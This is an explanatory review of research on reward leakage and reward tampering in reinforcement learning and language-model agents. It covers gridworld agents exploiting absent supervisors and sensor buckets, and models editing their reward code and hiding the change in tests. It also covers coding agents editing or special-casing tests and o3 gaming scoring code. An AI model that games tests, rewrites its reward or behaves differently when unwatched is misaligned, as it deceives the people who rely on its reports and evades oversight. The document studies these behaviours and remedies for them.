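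The method also needs a dense reward, one that changes informatively almost everywhere. The racing game's own reward is too sparse, so Byrd and colleagues replaced it with $e^{-d}\cos\theta$, where $d$ is the distance to the next waypoint and $\theta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the track. This reward acts as a sensor for position and heading. The car sometimes moved away from the middle of the track to get a more informative reading before correcting its course.

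Changing the colours of the images made almost no difference to the scores, as expected, because the policy never receives the images. Without retraining, the same racing policy also drove in a three-dimensional version of the game and steered a simulated robot through scans of two real buildings. In the buildings, the program computed the reward from the robot's position relative to recorded waypoints, so a real robot would still need some way to locate itself, even though the policy never receives the location.

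If nothing supplies the reward in the new setting, a model can estimate it from images. Byrd and colleagues tried this in Cartpole with 100,000 training samples. The policy that observes rewards scored 736 with estimated rewards, down from 836 with real ones. The policy that observes the state scored 189 with estimated states, no better than acting at random. With limited data, the reward, a single number, was much easier to estimate than the five numbers that describe the cart and pole.

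The policy can also teach a student that sees only images. In the three-dimensional racing game, it labelled actions for the student using DAgger. The student came close to the best achievable performance within 70,000 steps, far sooner than an agent learning from scratch. Once trained, the student needs no reward, because the images show the road and it can infer from them what its teacher learned from the reward. All of these results come from simulations with fixed dynamics, and Byrd and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

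### Scores on the screen

Atari games often show the player's score, so an agent that learns from the screen can see a running total of its reward. This is a particular problem for research on reward learning, in which a model learns to predict reward from demonstrations or human judgments and an agent then trains on those predictions. Researchers use Atari games because they can check the result against the true score. But if the model can see that score, it may not need to learn anything else about the game.

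Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained models to predict reward from the screen, then blurred parts of the image to find which ones mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, the model relied most consistently on the score display. The display changes on the same step as the reward, so the model can predict points by detecting a change in those pixels, without reading the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step after the reward, and the model followed the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became very noisy.

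The noisy model was still somewhat useful. Agents trained on its predictions scored 540 without the display and 712 with it. Agents trained on the true reward also scored lower without the display (934 versus 1,746), so the missing score may have affected the agents as well as the reward model. The paper gives no measure of spread for these figures.

Other researchers had already begun hiding the score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) covers it with a black background and withholds the signals for losing a life or ending an episode. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) masks the score and the number of lives left, and *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) masks every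 pixel related to the score.

An agent trained on the true reward can also come to depend on the displayed score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the score shown to a trained agent in Amidar, a maze game, without changing the rest of the game. Setting the score to random values or repeatedly resetting it to zero made the agent play worse, often because it died early. This does not establish that the agent was trying to raise the score, because Amidar is deterministic and the agent could have used the score to tell how far it had got and which move came next.

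### Success flags and episode endings

Imitation learning is supposed to work without any reward, but the simulator may reveal it anyway. In one common approach, adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from an expert and not from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Two common formulas are

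$$r = -\ln(1-D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = \ln D$$

If episodes can end early, the sign of the reward alone gives the agent information about the task. Rewards that are always positive favour long episodes, which suits a robot that must not fall over. Rewards that are always negative favour short episodes, which suits a maze.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on the Hopper task in which $D$ was fixed at 0.5. With the positive formula, each step earned $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever the agent did. Since a fall ends the episode, the agent learned to stay upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, and outperformed an agent that had copied the expert's actions directly. The agent did not need to observe the end-of-episode flag to learn this. The training program stops adding reward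 when an episode ends, so hiding the flag from the policy would not remove the incentive to stay upright.

A reward with the wrong sign can be just as misleading. If rewards are positive, an agent may move in loops to collect more of them instead of reaching its goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this incentive remains even with an ideal discriminator, which recognises expert behaviour perfectly and gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other.

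Simulators also leak information through other channels. *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (Dsouza, 2022) lists a flag that distinguishes a timeout from a true ending, and another that reports success. Dsouza deleted the part of the discriminator's training that used the demonstrations, which left a network that gave the same negative reward everywhere. On maze-like tasks with sparse rewards, agents trained this way learned quickly, while the standard method with demonstrations failed. This approach did not work in a maze with lava, where episodes could end well or badly, and dense-reward tasks were less sensitive to the leak. Choosing a constant reward by hand did not work either, which Dsouza could not fully explain.

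These leaks inflate results because a method gets credit for information the simulator supplied. According to the documentation of imitation, an imitation-learning library, a reward-learning method can solve the standard tasks MountainCar and CartPole by learning one bit, the sign of the reward. The leak also distorts comparisons, since an algorithm whose default reward sign happens to suit the task can beat a better algorithm.

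Kostrikov and colleagues address the leak by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that it can judge whether the expert would end there. But according to the library's documentation, this only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes instead, and by default the library does not let the affected methods train on anything else. This restriction does not apply to direct copying and DAgger, which learn from individual steps and so cannot use the length of an episode.

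Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, took a similar precaution with agents that earned reward only for reaching situations they could not predict. They noted that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, so they made death an ordinary event after which the game and the counting of reward continued. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Since death no longer cut off the reward, the researchers could attribute that behaviour to curiosity. Where fixed-length episodes are impractical, a control run without demonstrations gives a baseline. On Hopper, an imitation method would have to score well above a third of the expert's level to show that it had learned from the expert.

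## Does seeing the reward's inputs give an agent a reason to tamper with them?

An agent has a reason to tamper with an input to its reward if it can change the input and the change would raise the reward. Neither condition requires the agent to see the input. But seeing it can make tampering the best plan when it otherwise wouldn't be, because the agent can check whether an attempt worked and then stop or try again. Seeing the input can also give the agent a reason not to tamper, if it relies on the input for its own work and would do that work worse with a corrupted one. None of the experiments below compares otherwise identical agents with and without access to the reward's inputs, so the support for these effects is mainly theoretical.

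### Incentives as paths of arrows

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that one thing affects another. An arrow into a square, called an information link, shows what the agent observes before it decides.

Suppose a robot makes a single decision, which is to clean one half of a room, clean the other half, or cover the ceiling camera. Before deciding, it reads a dust sensor and a clock. Afterwards the camera takes a picture, and a program computes the reward from it. The robot never receives the picture. The main chain of arrows is

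$$\text{dirt} \to \text{dust sensor} \to \text{action} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}$$

with two more arrows, from the dirt to the picture and from the clock to the action.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study four properties that a variable $X$ can have in such a diagram, and prove which arrangements of arrows make each property possible.

| Property of $X$ | Meaning | Condition in the diagram | In the robot's case |
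|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent can earn more if it observes $X$ before deciding than if it does not | $X$ carries information about the reward beyond what the action and the other observations provide | The dirt and the dust sensor |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes some decision when $X$ changes | A path from $X$ to the decision, after removing useless information links | The dirt and the dust sensor |
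| Value of control | The agent could earn more by choosing how $X$ is set | A path from $X$ to the reward, after removing the same links | The dirt, the dust sensor and the picture |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's action affects its reward by way of $X$ | A path from the decision through $X$ to the reward | The picture |

An information link is useless if its observation fails the condition in the first row. The clock's link is useless because the time gives no information about the dirt or the picture.

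The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive compares two expected rewards. For every optimal policy, some action $d$ must give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U_{X_d} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid o\right]$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under action $d$, while everything else followed the agent's actual choice. For example, the robot might clean the floor, but the program might score the picture that covering the camera would have produced. If this swap changes the reward, the picture has an instrumental control incentive.

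The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on a picture it never sees. The opposite is true of the dirt's initial location. Knowing it would help the robot, but in this diagram the robot's action cannot change it. No variable can have both value of information and an instrumental control incentive in a single decision. An agent can't observe the result of an action before choosing it, so *Agent Incentives* defines value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect.

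These conditions show only whether the incentive is possible. It cannot exist without the path, whatever the probabilities and rewards. Even when the path is present, only some probabilities and rewards create the incentive, and the real ones may not. The diagram also does not measure the incentive's strength. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same graphical conditions govern intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy and not just whether control would benefit it.

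### Telling tampering apart from honest work

Cleaning the floor and covering the camera both change the reward through the picture, so the robot's diagram does not distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues solve this in their paper on reward tampering by adding a variable, $\Theta^O_t$, for the relationship between the world and what the sensor reports. The observation is then $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, and an action can reach the reward in two ways:

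$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

The agent changes the world through the first path and the sensor through the second. It can also tamper with the reward function itself through a similar path, $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, where $\Theta^R$ represents the rule for computing the reward. None of these paths requires an information link.

The grid with fake diamonds is an example of the sensor path. The agent sees only four tiles, above it and to its right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The grid contains one real diamond. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and the fakes stay in view as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

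In this grid the agent and the reward function share a view, so an agent that fills that view with fakes can no longer see what is really there. Everitt and colleagues note that this somewhat weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need accurate observations to earn later rewards. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can corrupt that camera without affecting its own view. Letting an agent see the reading that determines its reward can therefore mildly discourage tampering, provided the agent also depends on that reading and cannot get the same information elsewhere.

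### What changes with several decisions

Most agents act many times, so they can alter a reading, look at the result and act again. The conditions for a single decision don't automatically apply to them. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes two workarounds. One treats all the other decisions as fixed, which can mislead because a policy would normally adapt to new information or new powers. The other treats the whole policy as one decision, but this works only when there is a single agent, and it no longer identifies which decision an incentive belongs to.

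Researchers have extended only part of the theory to settings with several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete graphical test for value of information in these settings, for agents that remember enough of their past. It leaves control and response incentives to future work.

The single-decision test can fail in actor-critic training. The actor's objective is the critic's score for its action, and the action does not affect that score through the state of the world, so by that test the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But *Incentives from a causal perspective* points out that the actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic learns to predict real reward. Likewise, if tampering with a sensor raises the reward, an accurate critic will learn to score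 that action highly, even if the actor never sees the sensor.

### An example in which visibility changes the choice

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a good sensor reading and must commit to one of two routes. It can do the task honestly, which produces a good reading with probability 0.8 and carries no penalty. Or it can try to alter the sensor, where each attempt carries a penalty of 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.7.

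An agent that can't see the reading has to decide in advance how many attempts to make. With $n$ attempts it expects

$$1 - 0.3^n - 0.1n$$

An agent that can see the reading stops as soon as an attempt succeeds. It needs $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, attempts on average, for an average total penalty of about 0.143.

| Plan | Chance of a good reading | Average cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 |
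| Make one attempt | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.600 |
| Make two attempts | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.710 |
| Make three attempts | 0.973 | 0.30 | 0.673 |
| Retry until the reading is good | 1.00 | 0.143 | 0.857 |

Only an agent that sees the reading can use the last plan, so the agent tampers when it sees the reading and does the task when it doesn't. In both cases, its actions can affect the reward through the sensor, so a diagram of control paths alone would not be enough to predict the difference.

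More generally, if each tampering attempt carries a penalty of $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, retrying until one succeeds is worth $1 - c/q$. This is better than doing the task honestly with success rate $p$ when $c/q < 1 - p$. Improving honest performance therefore protects against tampering, as does making the exploit harder or increasing the penalty per attempt. In this example, an agent that succeeded honestly 90% of the time would do the task even if it could see the reading.

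The result also depends on the agent having to commit to one route. Suppose instead that it can do the task first and then alter the sensor, and that a failed attempt to alter it leaves the reading unchanged. An agent that cannot see the reading does best by doing the task and always making one tampering attempt, for an expected reward of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.84$. An agent that can see the reading tampers only if the task has failed, for an expected reward of $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.857$, or about 0.97. Seeing the reading increases the agent's expected reward but cuts the share of episodes with any tampering from 100% to 20%.

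### Supervisors, buckets and blocked views

The best-known experiments on these questions use small grids. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each grid a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designers want. They trained two standard reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid.

In the absent supervisor grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses another 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is. The hidden score subtracts 30 for crossing the tile in every episode. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

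This strategy works only because the agent can see whether the supervisor is present. If it could not, it would face an average punishment of 15 for taking the shortcut, so the shortcut would have to save more than 15 steps to be worth taking. The best hidden score is about 40, which implies that the safe route takes only about ten steps. The shortcut therefore cannot save enough steps, and the agent would do better to take the safe route every time. The agent exploits a gap in supervision, but it does not tamper, because it cannot change whether the supervisor is there.

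Leike and colleagues also describe a 2017 example by Stuart Armstrong in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view. Blocking the view tampers with an input to supervision. The agent needs to learn that doing so helps, but it does not need to see what the supervisor sees.

The tomato-watering grid tests whether agents will tamper with an observation they share with the reward function. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that appears watered, and plants dry out at random. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, every plant looks watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket even though it also distorted their own observations, presumably because an agent that stays in that cell collects the maximum reward and no longer needs accurate observations.

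Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text. They gave four language models the grid and the list of possible actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. In the tomato grid, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score, which is consistent with using the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

In the absent supervisor grid, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini's visible reward was 28.1, about what an agent would earn by always taking the shortcut and being punished half the time. The models could see the supervisor but did not use this information, perhaps because nothing in the prompt connected the supervisor with punishment.

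Reinforcement learning may have taught one model to behave differently when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models directly on the visible reward. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which again fits an agent that always takes the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its visible reward was too high for it to have been punished regularly, so these figures suggest that it took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. This is an inference from averages, and the larger model's training stopped before it had fully converged.

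### A button that satisfies the agent's needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents an extra reward for satisfying three artificial needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. The main task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the relevant event occurs. The extra reward at each step is the fall in

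$$D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$$

In some runs, the agent had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns 0.75, the initial value of $D$. Later uses only recover what the agent has lost since then as its needs grew, so the needs can yield at most 0.75 per episode. The best plan is to use the action once or twice and still complete the task. In a check of 200 layouts, such a plan always earned at least 1.46.

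The trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their choices stayed close to random, and when the needs grew slowly they pressed the reset button on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from random choice. Metoyer concludes that the free reset stopped the agents from learning the task, rather than teaching them to prefer tampering.

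Both the policy and the critic observed the needs, so these agents could see exactly what a press would earn. No version of the experiment hid the needs, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them contributed to the failure. A version that gave the needs only to the reward program would test this, although hiding them might also make the reward harder for the agent to predict.

With slow growth and the algorithm's usual settings, penalizing each press raised the number of runs that solved the task from 1 of 20 with no penalty to 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested 240 candidate rewards in worlds with no reset action and selected the best performers. With one of the selected rewards, all 20 runs solved the key-and-door task, but only 4 of 20 did once a penalty-free reset was available.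 A reward selected for good performance can still fail when agents gain access to an exploit that was absent during selection.

### Rewards stored in movable objects

Most simulators deliver the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection. In its three-dimensional world, an agent collects apples, and a program records the reward by moving one of two blocks. The agent's training process then reads the reward from the distance between the blocks.

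The agent can see the blocks and push them. Suppose the fixed block starts at position 0 and the program writes a reward of 1 by placing the other block at position 1. If the agent has pushed the fixed block back to −5, the measured reward is 6. The program always places the movable block relative to the fixed block's original position, so every later reward is also 5 too high. Pushing the movable block corrupts the reading only until the program next places it.

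REALab also has meters that record facts such as the number of apples collected, which only the program that provides feedback can read. But the agent can physically interfere with any object that carries feedback to it, because Kumar and colleagues wanted to drop the usual assumption that feedback is secure.

Their formal model gives the agent another option. As well as acting, it can submit a query, $K_t$, such as a question about an action it has not taken. The true feedback is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$, and the agent receives a possibly corrupted version of it:

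$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Decoupled approval, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), uses these queries to remove the benefit of tampering. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. Suppose carrying out $a$ adds an amount $c(a)$ to whatever rating the supervisor gives. The average training update is then

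$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[c(a)\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\right]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Pushing the block may still add 5 to a rating, but that bonus goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so on average it does not make pushing more likely.

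This works whether or not the agent can see the blocks. It requires a supervisor who can judge actions the agent hasn't taken, including their longer-term effects. It also requires that any corruption not favour particular queries. If tampering made the supervisor approve specifically of block-pushing, the two terms would no longer separate and the protection would fail.

### Language models that can reach their reward code

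Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more direct opportunity to tamper in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, from political flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then tested the models in a setting not used in training, where the models could read and edit a mock copy of their own training code, including the reward function.

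Models that had completed the curriculum changed the function to raise their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In 7 of those, they also edited unit tests in a way that hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Some of the edits looked benign, so the count may overstate deliberate tampering. With only 45 cases, reclassifying a few would change the rate noticeably. The comparison with the untrained model is harder to dismiss, but the two models had the same access and differed in their training. The study therefore shows that experience of gaming can affect what a model does with access to its reward code. It does not separate the effect of reading the code from the effect of being able to edit it.

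Metoyer reports that Africa and Ting later found that language models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward. A self-grading model has write access to its reward by design, so it can change the reward without an exploit.

### What the remedies assume about access

The simplest remedy is to remove write access by isolating or encrypting the system that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to stop arbitrarily capable agents, so they look for designs under which an agent would gain nothing by tampering, even if it could.

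The table shows what the best policy does under each of several designs in a grid whose floor tiles store the values of rocks and diamonds. The reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and is corrected when the agent passes the user.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges future plans by its current reward function and anticipates later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | The agent can apply its current reward function to imagined futures |
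| The same, but the agent ignores later changes when it plans | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | The same |
| The agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | The agent sees the corrections and knows how far to trust them |
| The agent uses the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds | The agent can predict how the user would have responded to that policy |

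The first two designs require the agent to have more access to its reward function than an ordinary agent, which may receive only the resulting numbers. An agent with the first design does not rewrite the function to make rewards easier to get, but it may protect a mistaken function from correction. The third and fourth designs can give the agent a reason to find out what the user wants. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent could go as far as forcibly interrogating the user.

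The first two designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if other parties could inspect the function, the agent might gain by changing it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Other remedies aim to prevent input tampering by giving the reward function more information, such as the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest view. In the grid with fake diamonds, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, moves right and stops, which is the honest solution. But a designer who knew the exact solution could program it directly, so a practical reward function has to recognise honest solutions in general.

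Alternatively, the reward can depend on the agent's beliefs. An agent that has filled its view with fake diamonds may still need to track where the real one is to predict what it will see later. To reward the agent based on this belief, the grader needs read access to the agent's internal state and a reliable way to interpret it. One agent might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another might store the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A grader that mistook one encoding for the other would reward the opposite of what the designer intended.

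A designer can also remove the path from the tampered variable to the reward. *Agent Incentives* considers a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, which gives it a reason to change users' opinions to get more clicks. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. The system can still influence opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward. This assumes that the system cannot alter the model and that the model's predictions leave out the effects of earlier recommendations.

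Penalising tampering, as Metoyer did, requires a program that can detect each attempt, which is easy for a labelled button and much harder for an unknown exploit. For the absent supervisor, Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as though someone is watching. This works only if the agent cannot tell when an inspection is under way. If it can, they suggest a training penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between its actions and the supervisor's presence. To compute that penalty, the training program needs information about when the supervisor was present, even if the agent does not have it.

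## Do language-model agents cheat more when they can see the tests or their score?

Coding agents cheat on tests far more often when they can read and edit the test files, and hiding the files nearly eliminates this. Hiding them also lowers honest performance somewhat, because tests contain information that the written task leaves out. A model that trains for long enough against a hidden grader can still learn to exploit it from the scores alone.

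### Tests that no honest program can pass

An agent that passes a test may have written a correct program or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark that an agent can pass only by cheating. Its tasks come from two existing benchmarks, one of bug fixes in real software projects and one of single-function programming problems, with the tests altered to contradict the written specification. In the one-off version, a single test requires the wrong output, for example 5 where the specification implies 4. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input.

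The prompt tells the agent to follow the specification, to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, and not to edit them. An agent that obeys will fail the tests, so any pass means it violated the specification or changed the tests. For the bug fixes, the researchers also discarded any altered tests that passed with the original human fix or with no change to the code.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. Some agents edited the tests and others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or returned different results on repeated calls, all of which the benchmark counts as cheating. On the conflicting bug fixes, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current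 ones.

### Full access, read-only access and hidden tests

Agents in this benchmark can read and edit the test files by default. Zhong and colleagues repeated the bug-fixing experiment with the files read-only, and again with the files hidden.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for models that mostly edit tests | High |
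| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Read-only access stopped agents from editing the tests but not from writing code tailored to them. It therefore worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing.

The near-zero rate for hidden tests is partly built into the design. An agent passes an impossible task only if it tries a shortcut and the shortcut works:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{try})$$

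Suppose an agent that can see the tests tries to cheat on 60% of tasks and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, for a measured cheating rate of 54%. If the tests are hidden, it cannot know that one of them expects 5 instead of 4, so its chance of success might fall to 1%. The measured rate would then be 0.6% even if the agent were just as willing to cheat. The experiment shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not whether agents also become less inclined to look for one. Most of the few passes with hidden tests came from agents that had written unusually permissive solutions to cope with unexpected tests.

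The lower performance on the original tasks is also hard to interpret. Agents may have lost information they needed for honest work, such as the exact name a function should have. But part of the drop may come from fewer successful cheats. Zhong and colleagues read some of the solutions to original tasks that an automated monitor had flagged, and most were cheats. Hiding the tests would prevent many of them from passing.

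### Feedback, instructions and a way out

In the main experiments, agents could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original bug fixes from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Knowing which tests failed helps agents find honest mistakes, but it also helps them see when they need to try another way to cheat.

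Whether feedback is worth giving depends on how often the tests are wrong. If a fraction $q$ of tasks have impossible tests, feedback adds about $3(1-q)$ honest solutions and $5q$ cheats per 100 tasks. The extra honest solutions outnumber the extra cheats when $q$ is below 37.5%. This estimate ignores cheating on tasks with sound tests, and the harm from one undetected cheat may outweigh the benefit of one extra honest solution.

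Instructions made a bigger difference. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting programming problems, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The prompt mattered less on the conflicting bug fixes, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. It had no statistically significant effect on the original programming problems.

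Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed little. The agents could still read and edit the tests, so access alone does not determine how much an agent cheats.

### When the scoring code is in view

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of long technical tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on another set, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of bypassing it.

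It also offers two other explanations, that RE-Bench tasks are harder and that they use different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts). Zhong and colleagues found that agents generally cheated more when they had more elaborate tools, which lends some support to the scaffolding explanation. Their results do not support the difficulty explanation, since agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy, perhaps because even cheating requires some understanding of the code.

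METR also checked the two sets of tasks differently. For RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores by hand, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found gaming. For HCAST, it used another model to flag suspicious runs for review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, both found two cases, the high-score check missed two others, and the flagging model missed one. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from how closely METR looked, so the figure is consistent with a large effect of visibility but does not measure that effect.

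METR also observed that in many runs of a task based on programming contests, o3 wrongly assumed the answers were available and wrote code to read them. Hiding information makes this kind of search fail, but it does not necessarily stop a model from searching.

METR also found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one RE-Bench task, whereas the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating. This may be because the strict prompt gave GPT-5 an acceptable alternative to passing the tests, while o3 was only told not to cheat and still had a score to maximise and no other way to finish.

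### Showing a model its score

An agent may learn to game a task by seeing only its score, without seeing any tests. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied this using the tasks from Anthropic's reward-tampering experiment. In the checklist task, a model earns a high reward only if it falsifies the checklist. After each attempt, the model saw its reward and, if the reward was too low, was prompted to reflect on how to do better. Earlier attempts stayed in its context, so it could learn from them without further training.

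GPT-4o-mini never altered the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of the sequences with feedback. Stronger models went from just above 0% to as much as 97%. Given the 10,000 single attempts, the extra tries alone are unlikely to explain this. But the reward always came with an instruction to reflect, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing the reward. Honest work also could not earn a high reward, so the feedback always pushed the models towards gaming.

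Later work uses feedback that an honest agent can satisfy. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild an interactive web data table in a different programming framework. The result had to be a reusable library that other developers could build into their own applications. A suite of 222 tests checked how the table behaved on a demonstration page. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

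Without the tests, the agents produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With them, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of the 12, at least one of four main features was missing from the library or unused, and the agent had built the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. Disabling the column-resizing code broke none of the 29 resizing tests in one run with a perfect score, but broke 12 in another.

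In the one feedback run that scored lower, the agent could have run the tests but never did, and it produced a real library that passed 161 tests. This supports the idea that using the tests caused the problem. Ma and colleagues do not call the behaviour cheating, because the tests were accurate and the tested features worked. It still fits the broad definition of specification gaming, since the user asked for a library and in one case did not receive one. The study covers one task with three runs per setting, so we cannot infer from it how common the behaviour is.

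Feedback can also help agents without giving them much opportunity to game the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one, and used hidden tests to judge the results. In one version of the experiment, an agent that failed a request was told only that verification had failed and could try one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The message gives the agent almost nothing to exploit, but it prompts the agent to look for a mistake it had missed. Repairs sometimes broke working code, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

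### Useful information without the answers

To measure how much tests help an honest agent, an experiment must show it some tests but hide the ones it could write code just to pass. Cuadron and Gupta came close to this in another experiment from the same paper. They asked agents to extend a project whose earlier features already worked. The agents could see the tests for those earlier features in one condition but not in the other, and they could not see the tests for the new request in either.

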